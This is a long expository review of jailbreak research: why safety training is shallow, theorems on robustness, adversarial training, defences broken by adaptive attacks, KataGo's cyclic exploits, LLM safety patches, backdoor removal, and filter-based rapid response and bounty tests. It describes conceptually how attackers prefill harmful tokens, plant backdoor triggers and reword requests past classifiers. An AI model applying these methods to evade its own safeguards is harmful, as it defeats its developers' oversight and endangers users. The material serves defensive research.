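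Wei and colleagues had no access to the training data or parameters of these models and describe their confirmation as indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the reasons for such failures "insufficiently understood". *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested whether techniques that a model resists individually succeed when combined, and interpreted the results as support for mismatched generalisation. The results are consistent with that explanation, but combining techniques can also intensify the conflict between objectives, so the test doesn't cleanly separate the two causes.

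A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens. The probability of a harmful reply is the probability of its first few tokens multiplied by the probability of the rest, given those tokens, so training can bring the product close to zero by lowering only the first factor. If something then gets the model to produce those tokens, the rest of the harmful reply is as likely as it was before safety training.

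A version of the model Llama 2 without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the harmful requests on a test. Starting its reply with a stock refusal phrase cut the rate to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. When the safety-trained version was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to give harmful content in 42.1% of cases, compared with almost none normally. The cause seems to be that the training examples don't show how to recover from a harmful start, because people who write example answers don't begin to help with a crime and then stop halfway.

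If shallow training is a cause of jailbreaks, deeper training should weaken several kinds of attack at once. Qi and colleagues added training examples in which a reply begins with harmful content and then turns into a refusal. The 42.1% success rate fell to 2.8%. A different attack, which searches for a string of characters to add to the request, fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one test set. Shallow training explains a good part of the vulnerability, but there must be some other cause as well, because the second attack still works about one time in five.

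Newer work explains the cause of the shallowness and shows that training can avoid it. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) traces it to training signals that are strong for early tokens and fade for later ones. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves a version of this for two common training methods, under assumptions about how the original model continues a reply. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains a model to reason about safety and finds that it differs from the original throughout the reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model write an assessment of the request before it decides, and most of the change then occurs in the assessment.

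These measurements show how far training has moved the model's word probabilities at each position, but not whether attacks fail. A model could differ from its original version at every position and still misjudge a well-disguised request.

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reviews evidence that a single direction in a model's internal activity can control refusal, and that safety depends on a small fraction of the model's neurons. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that such findings come from particular models and attacks and don't show that safety as a whole is a separate part of the model. Even where the findings hold, they locate the safeguard rather than the flaw. Knowing which neurons produce a refusal makes it easier to switch refusal off, but it doesn't tell a developer how to make those neurons respond to every harmful request.

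### What the theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to prove that some weakness is unavoidable. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues construct an artificial task in which a classifier can't be both very accurate and robust. Each input contains one strong clue, which points to the right label 95% of the time and can't be reversed by small changes. It also contains many weak clues, each only slightly related to the label. Together they are right more than 99% of the time, but an attacker can shift each one just enough to make them look like the clues for the other label.

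Suppose a classifier gets 99% of 1,000 inputs right, and the strong clue is wrong in 50 of those 1,000. The classifier makes at most 10 mistakes overall, so it must follow the weak clues over the strong one in at least 40 of these 50. The attacker can make each of the other 950 inputs look like one of the 50, with the strong clue pointing one way and the weak clues the other. The classifier will again follow the weak clues, which are now wrong, at least 80% of the time. It therefore gets at most 190 of the 1,000 inputs right under attack, or 19%.

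In general, if the strong clue is right with probability *p* and the classifier's error rate is *δ*, its accuracy under attack is at most *δp*/(1 − *p*). A classifier that used only the strong clue would score 95% with or without the attack. In this task, a classifier can gain the last few points of accuracy only by losing nearly all its robustness, and more data would not help.

The proof assumes a task with a particular structure, and nobody has shown that photographs or language have it. Tsipras and colleagues concede that people seem to be both accurate and robust, though they add that models beat people on some benchmarks. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar task in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training settles on a fragile one. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) cites some evidence of a trade-off in practice, from a comparison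 of 18 image networks in which the more accurate ones were also more vulnerable.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits a classifier's error rate under attack into the share of inputs it gets wrong even without an attack and the share it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them over. The split holds for any classifier and doesn't by itself imply that reducing one share must increase the other.

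Other limits come from geometry alone. In a space with many dimensions, nearly every point is close to any region that isn't tiny. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions, at least 99% of the surface lies within about 0.05 of a mistake, however that 1% is arranged. For comparison, two random points on the sphere are typically about 1.4 apart. On such a sphere, a classifier with even a small error rate would be open to attack almost everywhere.

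This calculation assumes that inputs are spread evenly over the sphere, and photographs are not. Ilyas and colleagues say that such theories often fail to match how networks behave, and one of their experiments supports this. They rebuilt a set of training pictures to keep only the features that a robust network used, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. The new network was much harder to fool than one trained on the originals, although the pictures had the same number of dimensions.

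Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain conditions, a prompt can bring back behaviour that training has made rare. They treat the model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part with a small weight *α*. Each sentence in the prompt that is typical of the bad part makes it more likely that the text comes from that part. If each sentence multiplies the odds by about *e*^*β*, the bad part dominates after roughly log(1/*α*)/*β* sentences. The exact guarantee is a prompt of (log(1/*α*) + log(1/*ε*) + log 4)/*β* sentences, where *ε* here is the remaining gap between how badly the model behaves and how badly the bad part behaves.

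Wolf and colleagues estimate log(1/*α*) at 18 to 30 and *β* at 5 to 20 for models of the Llama family. If log(1/*α*) is 18 and *β* is 5, the bad part starts with a weight of about one in 66 million. With *ε* at 0.1, the formula gives 4.3 sentences, so five are enough. If further training made the bad part a thousand times rarer, the attacker would need only about one and a half more sentences. A fixed instruction to behave well, placed before the user's text, also lengthens the necessary prompt but doesn't prevent the attack.

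The theorem doesn't apply if *α* is exactly zero, and it also makes strong assumptions. The bad part has to behave badly after every possible prompt, and a real model may not contain such a part. Wolf and colleagues had no way to extract one, so they used a copy of the model that they had trained to behave badly. The safety-trained model did start behaving badly after about as many sentences as they predicted, but the behaviours were attitudes, such as being disagreeable or opposing immigration. A model that adopts a hostile tone doesn't necessarily give competent help with a weapon. The theorem also covers only a fixed model without a filter that reads the prompt or the reply.

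*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a newer formal limit on how much a model's rated quality can improve for a given distance from the original model. This is a different question from what a hostile prompt can make the model produce.

None of these theorems rules out a robust network for real tasks. Goodfellow and colleagues point to an older theorem, which shows that a network with a large enough hidden layer can represent any function as closely as one likes, including a function that resists small changes to its input. Suitable parameters therefore exist, but the theorem provides no way to find them.

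## Retraining a model against attacks: image classifiers, Go programs and language models

A developer who learns of an attack on a model can add the attack to the training data, with the correct response, and train the model further. This is the closest thing a neural network has to a software patch. Its effectiveness varies widely, and a developer who says a jailbreak is patched could mean any of three things.

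The announcement could mean that the reported input stops working, that its whole attack family stops working, or that attacks in general become harder. In the third case, people who know about the repair and may try anything need more time, computing power or skill than before. Only actual attackers can establish whether this is so, and they have to record how much time, computing power and skill they used.

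### Finding the worst input and training on it

Ordinary training reduces a network's average error on its examples. Adversarial training reduces the error on the worst input that an attacker could make from each example. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a single formula:

min over *θ* of E[ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

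Here *x* is a picture, *y* its right label, *θ* the network's parameters and *L* the error. The attacker adds a change *δ* from a set *S* of allowed changes, which for pictures usually means that no pixel's value may change by more than a fixed amount. In the inner part of the formula, the attacker chooses *δ* to make the error as large as possible. In the outer part, the developer chooses *θ* to keep this largest error small, on average (E) over all the examples.

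Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the training alternates between an approximate search and a correction:

1. Take a training picture and shift it to a random point within the limit.
2. Calculate, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would raise the error, and move it a small step that way.
3. Bring any pixel that has gone beyond the limit back to the edge.
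4. Repeat the last two steps a fixed number of times.
5. Adjust the parameters to reduce the error on the resulting picture, and go on to the next one.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, Mądry and colleagues limited the change to each pixel to 8 on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, and searched in seven steps of 2. A pixel with a brightness of 120 could end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The search takes seven passes through the network for every picture and the correction takes one more, so the training takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

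Their network classified 95.2% of test pictures correctly after ordinary training. After adversarial training, it classified 87.3% correctly without an attack and 45.8% under a 20-step search within the same limit. Mądry and colleagues called this "still far from satisfactory" but thought that secure networks were achievable. They found that robustness requires a bigger network. When they trained a very small one against the strong attack, it put every picture in the same category.

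An experiment by Mądry and colleagues shows that a repair can stop one attack and no others. They trained a network only on pictures from a quicker attack, which makes one large step instead of several small ones. The network learned to recognise those pictures, but it got worse at ordinary ones and had no resistance to the multi-step search. Even training against the multi-step search covers only the changes that the developer put into *S*. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell sharply once the attacker could change the pictures slightly more than the training limit allowed.

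Researchers now compare such networks on RobustBench, a public ranking that runs the same set of strong attacks against every entry. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and Kailkhura, 2024) describes a network that set the record at the time for CIFAR-10. It classified about 94% of pictures correctly without an attack and about 74% under attack. The limit was the same 8 brightness levels, but the attacks were stricter than those of 2017. The network needed to be much larger and to train on many millions of extra pictures generated by another network. A smaller network in the same paper narrowly beat the previous record of about 71% under attack, with about a fifth less computation for training.

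That is a large gain for seven years of work on one small benchmark, and it makes attacks within the limit harder in general. An attacker can still get the network to misread about one picture in four. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that, with more data and computing, robustness would level off near 90%. People also scored about 90% on the altered pictures in a small test, because some of the changes had made the original object unrecognisable. The test itself therefore explains the gap above 90%, but the network's shortfall between 74% and 90% is real, and by their estimate it would be impractical to close with scale alone.

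### Defences that failed once the attacker adapted

A defended network's accuracy means little unless we know which attack it was tested against. The 2017 network scored 56.1% against the one-step attack, ten points better than against the 20-step search. A researcher who had tried only the one-step attack would have unintentionally overstated the strength of the defence.

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. Such attacks have defeated many published defences. Defensive distillation, an early defence that trains a second network on the outputs of the first, failed against an attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner within about a year. In 2017 the same two researchers got past ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences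 that a leading conference had accepted that year. Seven of them worked mainly by disrupting the calculation in step 2 above. For instance, a defence can round off pixel values so that a tiny change in brightness seems to have no effect on the error. Inputs that fool the network still exist, and an attacker can find them by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation during the search. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

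Researchers responded by testing their own defences with adaptive attacks before publication, but this helped less than one might expect. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defences, nearly all of which their inventors had tried to test this way, and defeated all of them. Someone who has spent months on a defence is probably not the best person to break it, and has less reason to keep trying after the first attack fails. Adversarial training did well in these reviews. Its accuracy fell by a few points as attacks improved, while that of many rival methods fell almost to zero.

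### Certificates from random noise

A proof would end this contest, because no later attack can overturn it. Randomised smoothing gives one for a limited kind of attack. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take an ordinary classifier and show it many copies of the picture, each with fresh random noise of strength *σ* on every pixel. The smoothed classifier gives whatever answer comes up most often. A small change to the picture can shift these votes only a little, so if the winner has a clear lead, no small change can overturn the result. If the leading answer has probability *p*ₐ and the runner-up has probability *p*ᵦ, the answer can't change within a radius of

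*R* = (*σ*/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*ₐ) − Φ⁻¹(*p*ᵦ))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. *R* measures the total change as a distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose *σ* is 0.5, and "cat" gets 90% of the votes and "dog" gets 10%. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so *R* is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64. An attacker who spreads a distance of 0.64 evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture can move each one by about 3 brightness levels out of 255. The RobustBench attacks may move every value by 8 levels, a distance of 1.74, so this certificate would not cover them. Even if "cat" got 99.9% of the votes, *R* would be about 1.55, which is still too small.

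More noise gives a larger radius, but it also hides more of the picture, so the classifier makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Each certificate also takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues ran the network on 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, and the result still has a small chance of being wrong because they estimate the probabilities from a sample. On ImageNet, a standard collection of larger photographs, they certified the right answer within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of test pictures.

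For those pictures, no attack within the radius can succeed. But the proof depends on a measure of distance under which a small change doesn't alter the meaning. A pupil who turns a worksheet into a short story has changed every word of the message, so the result would fall outside any radius small enough to certify.

### KataGo, a program that keeps getting repairs

Go offers a clearer test of patching than photographs do, because attackers can only make legal moves and the rules determine who wins. Two players place black and white stones on a grid, and each tries to surround territory and capture the other's stones. KataGo is a free Go program far stronger than any human. It learned by playing against itself, and it chooses moves by combining a neural network's evaluations with a search through possible continuations. Visits, the number of positions it examines per move, measure how much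 it searches. KataGo also suits this test because its developer has been repairing it in public since 2022.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo by training a second program against a frozen copy of it. The attacker could query KataGo's network to predict its replies but could not see its parameters. The first exploit involved passing. A game ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules that KataGo used, players don't score territory that still contains enemy stones. The attacker left a few hopeless stones in KataGo's territory. KataGo treated them as already captured and passed, and so lost. Without search, KataGo lost 99.9% of games this way. The attacker's training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's, and human amateurs could easily beat the attacker.

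Wang and colleagues fixed the passing weakness with a rule in the program's code, outside the network. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the rule forbids KataGo to pass until it has no legal moves left outside its own territory. The repaired program played about as well as before. They then trained a new attacker against it and confirmed that none of its wins came from the passing trick. So the rule stopped the whole family of attacks, as a software patch would, because they all depended on one action that a programmer could forbid.

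The new attacker still won most games. It led KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded and captured the ring, which KataGo failed to detect was in danger. This cyclic attack won 95.7% of games against the repaired program at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo plays far better than the best humans. It won 72% against the version without the passing rule at ten million visits. Human experts also learned to play the attack themselves.

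No simple rule can stop a Go program's stones from being surrounded, so the next repair required retraining the network. In December 2022, David Wu, who created KataGo, began starting 0.08% of its practice games from cyclic positions. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent as online players sent in new examples. The retrained networks learned to beat the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers against these networks and tried two further repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

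| Repair | Attack trained afterwards | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | Cyclic | 95.7% at 4,096 visits |
| Practice on cyclic positions, up to May 2023 | Updated cyclic | 47% at 4,096 |
| The same, up to December 2023 | Updated cyclic | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 |
| The same, up to December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 91% at 512 |
| Positions from both those attacks added, up to May 2024 | Cyclic with a larger ring | 56% at 65,536 |
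| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Last attacker in the series | 42% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Cyclic, from a separate start | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 |
| A different type of network | Updated cyclic | 78% at 65,536 |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the same research group. Wang and colleagues had already obtained the 47% figure. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits, so nearly all of these losses were by a program that no human could beat in a normal game. The other type of network was weaker and needed 32,768 visits to reach the level of top humans.

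The most thorough attempt ran for nine rounds. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo until it resisted the latest attacker, then trained the attacker until it won again or reached a computing limit. With a moderate amount of search, KataGo came to beat each attacker it had trained against in more than 95% of games, and it continued to beat earlier attackers in later rounds. But the last attacker, trained with about a quarter as much computing as KataGo, still won 42% of games when KataGo used a very high level of search. A separately trained attacker needed less than 5% as much computing as KataGo.

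All the attackers in the series captured a ring of stones, but the rings differed in size, place on the board and the shape of the group inside. These differences are subtle to a human player, and the defence is about equally easy in every case. Novices can learn it from a short explanation. KataGo learned to counter the variants it had encountered but did not learn the general defence, so by this test retraining patched individual cyclic attacks one after another but not the family as a whole.

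A KataGo developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, explained why new variants keep appearing. The ring may enclose a large space, a small one or none, may be solid or loosely connected, and may or may not be in a race with another group outside, and these features combine into an enormous number of situations. KataGo's ordinary games include enough fights between large groups for it to learn them well, but rings are rare when it plays against itself, and what it learns about other groups doesn't carry over well. Each attacker stops searching after finding one or two of the gaps, because those are enough.

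In the gift attack, which doesn't involve rings, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. It predicts that it can take one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the move. The same developer checked the network's raw outputs and found that its predictions for these positions did not change when he switched the rule. The network had apparently learned to ignore the rule because it almost never matters. The mistake unfolds over two or three moves, so more search usually reveals it.

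By the end, attacks in general were harder at high levels of search, but the evidence points the other way at low levels. The original cyclic attacker did well against an undefended KataGo however many positions KataGo searched, while one new attacker's win rate against the retrained version fell from 81% to 4% when KataGo searched eight times as many positions. At 256 visits per move, though, the same new attacker was winning more than 60% of games after 500 GPU-days of training, less than the original attacker had needed to learn to beat the undefended program. Retraining therefore gives more protection to a developer who can run more search per move.

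Tseng and colleagues also found that blocking any one fixed attack takes little computing. During the nine rounds, they used 18 times as much computing to find new attacks as to train KataGo to resist them. They conclude that a developer might fully secure a Go program by training it against a large enough collection of attacks, if somebody found a way to generate varied attacks with less computing. That is a reason for some optimism, but the number of possible ring situations suggests that the collection would have to be very large.

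KataGo was still being trained on its blind spots through 2025, according to the project's *Extra Networks* page. The page warns that one popular network, which some users had tuned privately in 2024, may lack the latest fixes. According to KataGo's update notes, the project began using transformers, the type of network behind language models, for its main training run in August 2026. The notes describe these networks as stronger and more efficient but do not mention cyclic attacks. Tseng and colleagues had already tested a transformer, the "different type of network" in the table, to see whether KataGo's older design, which processes the board in small patches, caused the weakness. Their transformer lost 78% of its games, so the new design alone is unlikely to have solved the problem, although nobody seems to have published an attack on the 2026 networks.

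### Refusal training and known jailbreaks

Developers who want to do the same for a language model have no fixed limit *S*. An attacker can write any message, so developers cannot search a small region for the worst one. Text also changes in whole words, which makes it harder to calculate the direction that raises the error. Developers therefore mostly train the model on examples that pair prohibited requests with refusals and harmless requests with useful answers. They add new jailbreaks as testers and users report them.

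Results from before 2025 look much like those for KataGo. Claude v1.3, for example, resisted the role-play attacks that Wei and colleagues tried but gave way to others. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) came closer to the min-max formula by running an automatic search for harmful strings of characters during training, so that the model was always trained against fresh attacks. The resulting model resisted that search very well, but it was much less resistant to attacks that pursued the same aim by rephrasing the request in ordinary language. Qi and colleagues proposed training on replies that begin badly and then turn into a refusal. This is a better precedent because it weakened more than one kind of attack, although it did not stop them completely.

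Newer defences have also failed, as the defences for images did. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and against hidden instructions in documents that a model reads. The defences included retrained models, special instructions and filters. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Nasr and colleagues adapted general search methods to each defence, used ample computing power, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. This result shows what a determined and well-equipped attacker can do. An attacker with a few hours and an ordinary account might do much worse, so the defences may still have some value in practice. But the result does mean that a low attack success rate in a defender's own test is weak evidence that attacks in general have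 become harder.

### A claim of zero jailbreaks

*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that vendors patch models as they patch software, by sending customers small safety updates between major versions. The patch is a sequence of 50 learned vectors that the customer's system places in front of every input. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, this adds 0.003% more parameters and leaves the existing ones unchanged. Arif and colleagues first train the patch to imitate a safer model's answers. They then train it on pairs of answers to the same request, one from the safer model and one from the unpatched model, to prefer the safer model's answer.

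In tests on three models, each of three kinds of jailbreak succeeded on all 100 harmful requests without a patch and on none with one. The patches had not been fitted to those particular attacks, so this is better than blocking a list of reported inputs, and it is some evidence that the patches stop whole families of attacks.

The attacks that Arif and colleagues call adaptive were adaptive only in a narrow sense. In one, an attacking model rewrites its prompt after reading the target's reply, but it had only five attempts per request, while the paper that introduced the method reports success in twenty. Another was a simplified version of the search for a string of characters, and the third used ready-made templates from a public website. Nobody designed an attack with knowledge of the patch, for example by running the search on the patched model until it found a string that cancels the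 effect of the 50 vectors. The test was also undemanding, because the unpatched models were so weak that five attempts were always enough.

A test can also miss a working attack by chance. If an attack works on 3% of requests, a test of 100 requests will show no successes about one time in twenty, so a score of zero does not rule out a true rate of nearly 3%. Universal jailbreaks are rare, and a test with three standard methods would probably never find one. In their conclusion, Arif and colleagues leave stronger adaptive attacks as an open question and describe their patches as a complement to full safety training.

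Their results on combining patches deserve more attention than the figure of zero. They made one patch against toxic language, one against gender bias and one for refusing harmful requests, and tried to apply all three to Llama 2.

| Patches on Llama 2 | Toxic rate | Harmful requests handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10% |
| Toxicity patch only | 43% | not reported |
| One patch trained on the three problems in turn | 85% | 94% |
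| Three patches placed one after another | 93% | 100% |
| Average of three separate patches | 99% | 8% |

In every combination, most of the protection against toxic language disappeared, even though Arif and colleagues mixed examples of the earlier problems into the later training in the first two. Software patches can conflict too, but a vendor doesn't expect this month's patch to undo most of last month's. A developer who repairs a model repeatedly has to rerun the tests for every earlier repair and may have to choose which weakness to leave open.

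Patches can also reduce a model's general ability. The toxicity patch hardly changed the scores of two Llama models on a standard test of knowledge, but the score of a third model, Aya-23, fell from 49.4% to 44.0%. The patch had worked best on Aya-23, reducing its toxic rate from 88.3% to 1.7%.

### When the weakness does have a cause to remove

Some repairs change the model's parameters. *Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) deals with backdoors, which an attacker plants by adding poisoned examples to a model's training data. The model still refuses harmful requests unless they contain a secret trigger, such as a particular phrase. In the paper's scenario, a user reports one harmful answer, and the developer has to repair the model without knowing the trigger or even whether one exists.

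Their method first scores each word of the reported request by how strongly it contributed to the harmful answer. It then splits the words into high-scoring and low-scoring groups and takes the high-scoring group as the trigger. Next, it inserts this trigger at various places in other harmful requests and trains the model to refuse those requests both with and without the trigger. The training also penalises any change in how the model answers harmless questions.

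Gao and colleagues argue that simpler retraining tends to make the model refuse only the reported request, while the trigger still works in others. They report that their own method removes the backdoor, even when attackers design triggers to evade it. Nobody has yet published an independent attempt to break the method comparable to the reviews of the image defences.

A planted backdoor is the easiest weakness to patch, because it has a specific trigger that a developer can hope to find. Gao and colleagues say that the method is also reliable when the developer can't tell whether a backdoor or ordinary imperfect training caused the failure. Much of the benefit in such cases presumably comes from the extra refusal training, since a jailbreak such as the pupil's story works through the framing of the whole message and may contain no short phrase for the method to isolate.

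## Filters and monitoring around a model, and the copies they cannot reach

Retraining changes the model itself, and a new round can undo part of an earlier one. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can instead leave the model unchanged and change the safeguard classifiers that check messages and replies, the logs its staff search for abuse, and the rules for closing accounts. The model keeps its weakness, but users can exploit it only if their messages and the model's answers get past the classifiers.

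### From report to release

Suppose the developer hosts the homework tutor, and a teacher notices that pupils get full answers by asking for a story. She first has to find someone to report it to. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies take reports of jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons through bounty programmes that a researcher has to be admitted to. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the address xAI (now SpaceXAI) gives for such problems and got only an automated reply.

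An engineer then has to reproduce the problem. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that this is hard with language models because they are probabilistic and their outputs vary with context. If the pupil's story works one time in five, an engineer who tries it three times has about an even chance of seeing nothing wrong.

Next, the developer collects or generates variants of the attack with other characters, plots and school subjects. It trains the classifier on these variants and on harmless messages, including ordinary requests for stories. It then sets a threshold, the score above which the classifier blocks a message. A lower threshold blocks more attacks, but also more requests from pupils who only want a story. When the test results look acceptable, the developer switches its servers to the new classifier, as Anthropic did for Claude Fable 5 after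 a jailbreak in June 2026.

Monitoring continues after the new classifier is released. People looking for a way round it will usually trigger it many times first, and the developer can suspend their accounts. Without suspensions, even a good filter gives little protection against a patient attacker. If each attempt independently had a 3% chance of getting through, someone who could try a hundred times would very probably succeed. An attacker suspended after five attempts would have only a 14% chance per account and would need a new identity to continue.

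The biggest difference from software is how the fix is released. Software owners have to install each patch themselves. The tutor's pupils don't, because the new classifier checks every pupil's next message, as long as the developer updates all the versions it still serves. The developer also publishes no corrected code, so attackers can't do what Himanshu Anand did with React and work back from the patch to the flaw. They have to test the new classifier to find out what it lets through.

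### Blocking a family from one example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a classifier can learn to block an attack family from very few examples. The experiment used an ordinary and an altered version of six published jailbreak techniques, including gradual escalation over several messages and encoded requests. The altered version of the encoded requests, for instance, used a different encoding. The developer in the experiment saw only examples of the ordinary version.

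For each technique, Peng and colleagues gave a language model a successful attack. The model summarised the strategy and then wrote attacks in the same style for other harmful requests, a thousand times in all. They trained an 8-billion-parameter classifier on these attacks, mixed with harmless queries, and set its threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged. They ran the test with three chat models, including GPT-4o.

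After a single example of each technique, the success rate of the ordinary versions fell by a factor of more than 240, and that of the altered versions by a factor of more than 15. Much of this drop came from training the classifier on the generated variants. Without them, attacks of both kinds succeeded about 12% of the time on average, compared with 1.3% when the classifier had trained on the full thousand. In a simpler defence, a language model wrote text-matching rules to block the known attacks. The rules blocked those and also did well against the ordinary versions, but did much worse against the altered ones, presumably because they matched the wording more than the technique.

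This is good evidence that a developer can patch a family, or most of one, without waiting for many reports. The factor of 15 is the better of the two figures for judging what happens when attackers adapt, but it is probably still too favourable. Peng and colleagues chose the altered versions in advance, and nobody searched for new attacks against the retrained classifier. They acknowledge that attackers who know the method may be able to get around it. A year later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to twelve published defences, and most of those defences failed.

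Peng and colleagues also assume that the developer notices the first attack. In their set-up, a slower check finds harmful answers only after users have received them, so the first people to use a new jailbreak succeed. They point out that rapid response may be inadequate where a single answer can cause serious harm, and works better where an attacker needs many exchanges over a long period.

### A patch every 24 hours

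*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a schedule. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer in the paper is hypothetical, and the numbers are illustrative.

This developer collects jailbreaks that its classifiers detect, that people post online, or that testers submit for a bounty. It also buys jailbreaks on black markets if a novice criminal could afford them. It adds them to the training data and updates the chat model and its classifiers every 24 hours. Users have to prove their identity, which makes it hard for banned users to return, and staff report the worst cases to the authorities.

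A day can be fast enough because of the kind of attacker the safety case considers, a novice with less than 30,000 dollars who needs at least two weeks of work, and perhaps months, to cause large-scale harm. Suppose this person would make *Q* requests a day if the model had no safeguards, and that getting *r* requests past the safeguards takes *E*(*r*) extra days. Then the safeguards delay the work as follows:

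chance of success after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days with safeguards = chance of success after *r*/*Q* days without them

An attacker who makes three requests a day needs 20 days to get 60 answers. If getting past the safeguards adds 100 days, the total is 120 days, and many people would give up before then. A universal jailbreak removes nearly all of the extra time for as long as it works. The attacker gets three answers if the developer stops it after one day, and 90 answers if it lasts a month.

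Some attacks will survive the daily update, so the developer allows itself one month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the model. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeated every safeguard. The overall risk took three months to cross the developer's limit, so a month was short enough. They call the month arbitrary, and the three-month figure comes from the simulation's example settings. A developer could use the same method with its own estimates to work out how quickly it needs to patch. For harms that an attacker can cause within days, Clymer and colleagues concede that the developer probably couldn't update quickly enough.

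A developer would also have to check that the daily patches work. Clymer and colleagues suggest that whenever a tester finds a jailbreak, the developer should make several edited versions of it and give each to a different tester. This shows how well patching works against many variants, not just the one found. Updating the chat model itself every day carries a further risk, because a new patch can weaken earlier ones, as in the tests by Arif and colleagues, and a day leaves little time to check for this.

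### What happened when people attacked the filters

Anthropic has published the most detailed results on how well filters withstand human attackers, although it was testing its own product. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters built from a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to block and to allow. For chemical weapons, the list prohibits help with obtaining or purifying restricted chemicals and allows school chemistry. A language model writes example conversations for every item on the list, and the developers add translations, paraphrases and versions wrapped in known jailbreaks. They train two classifiers on this material. One reads the user's message, and the other scores the reply as the model writes it and can stop it at any point. To cover a new kind of harm, the developers edit the list and generate new examples.

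Sharma and colleagues tested two systems. The first was a prototype. They invited 405 people to a bounty programme, of whom about 183 actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten prohibited questions. The testers spent an estimated 4,700 hours on this (90% confidence interval about 3,200 to 7,400). None of their 113 reports got all ten questions answered with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which would make it useless as a product.

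The second system used smaller classifiers, and its developers expanded the list of permitted content and reset the thresholds. It blocked 95% of 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used methods absent from its training, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It raised the refusal rate on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computing than the model alone. However, Sharma and colleagues had tested this system only automatically, without bounty hunters. The evidence from human attackers therefore applies only to the first system, which was too strict to use.

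The reports from the bounty programme also show where the filter was weak. The most successful testers mostly reworded a question until it sounded harmless, or asked for very long answers that scored well in the automatic grading but were little use to a criminal. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until staff found an ordinary, fixable bug in the surrounding code, which kept sending text to the user for up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged it.

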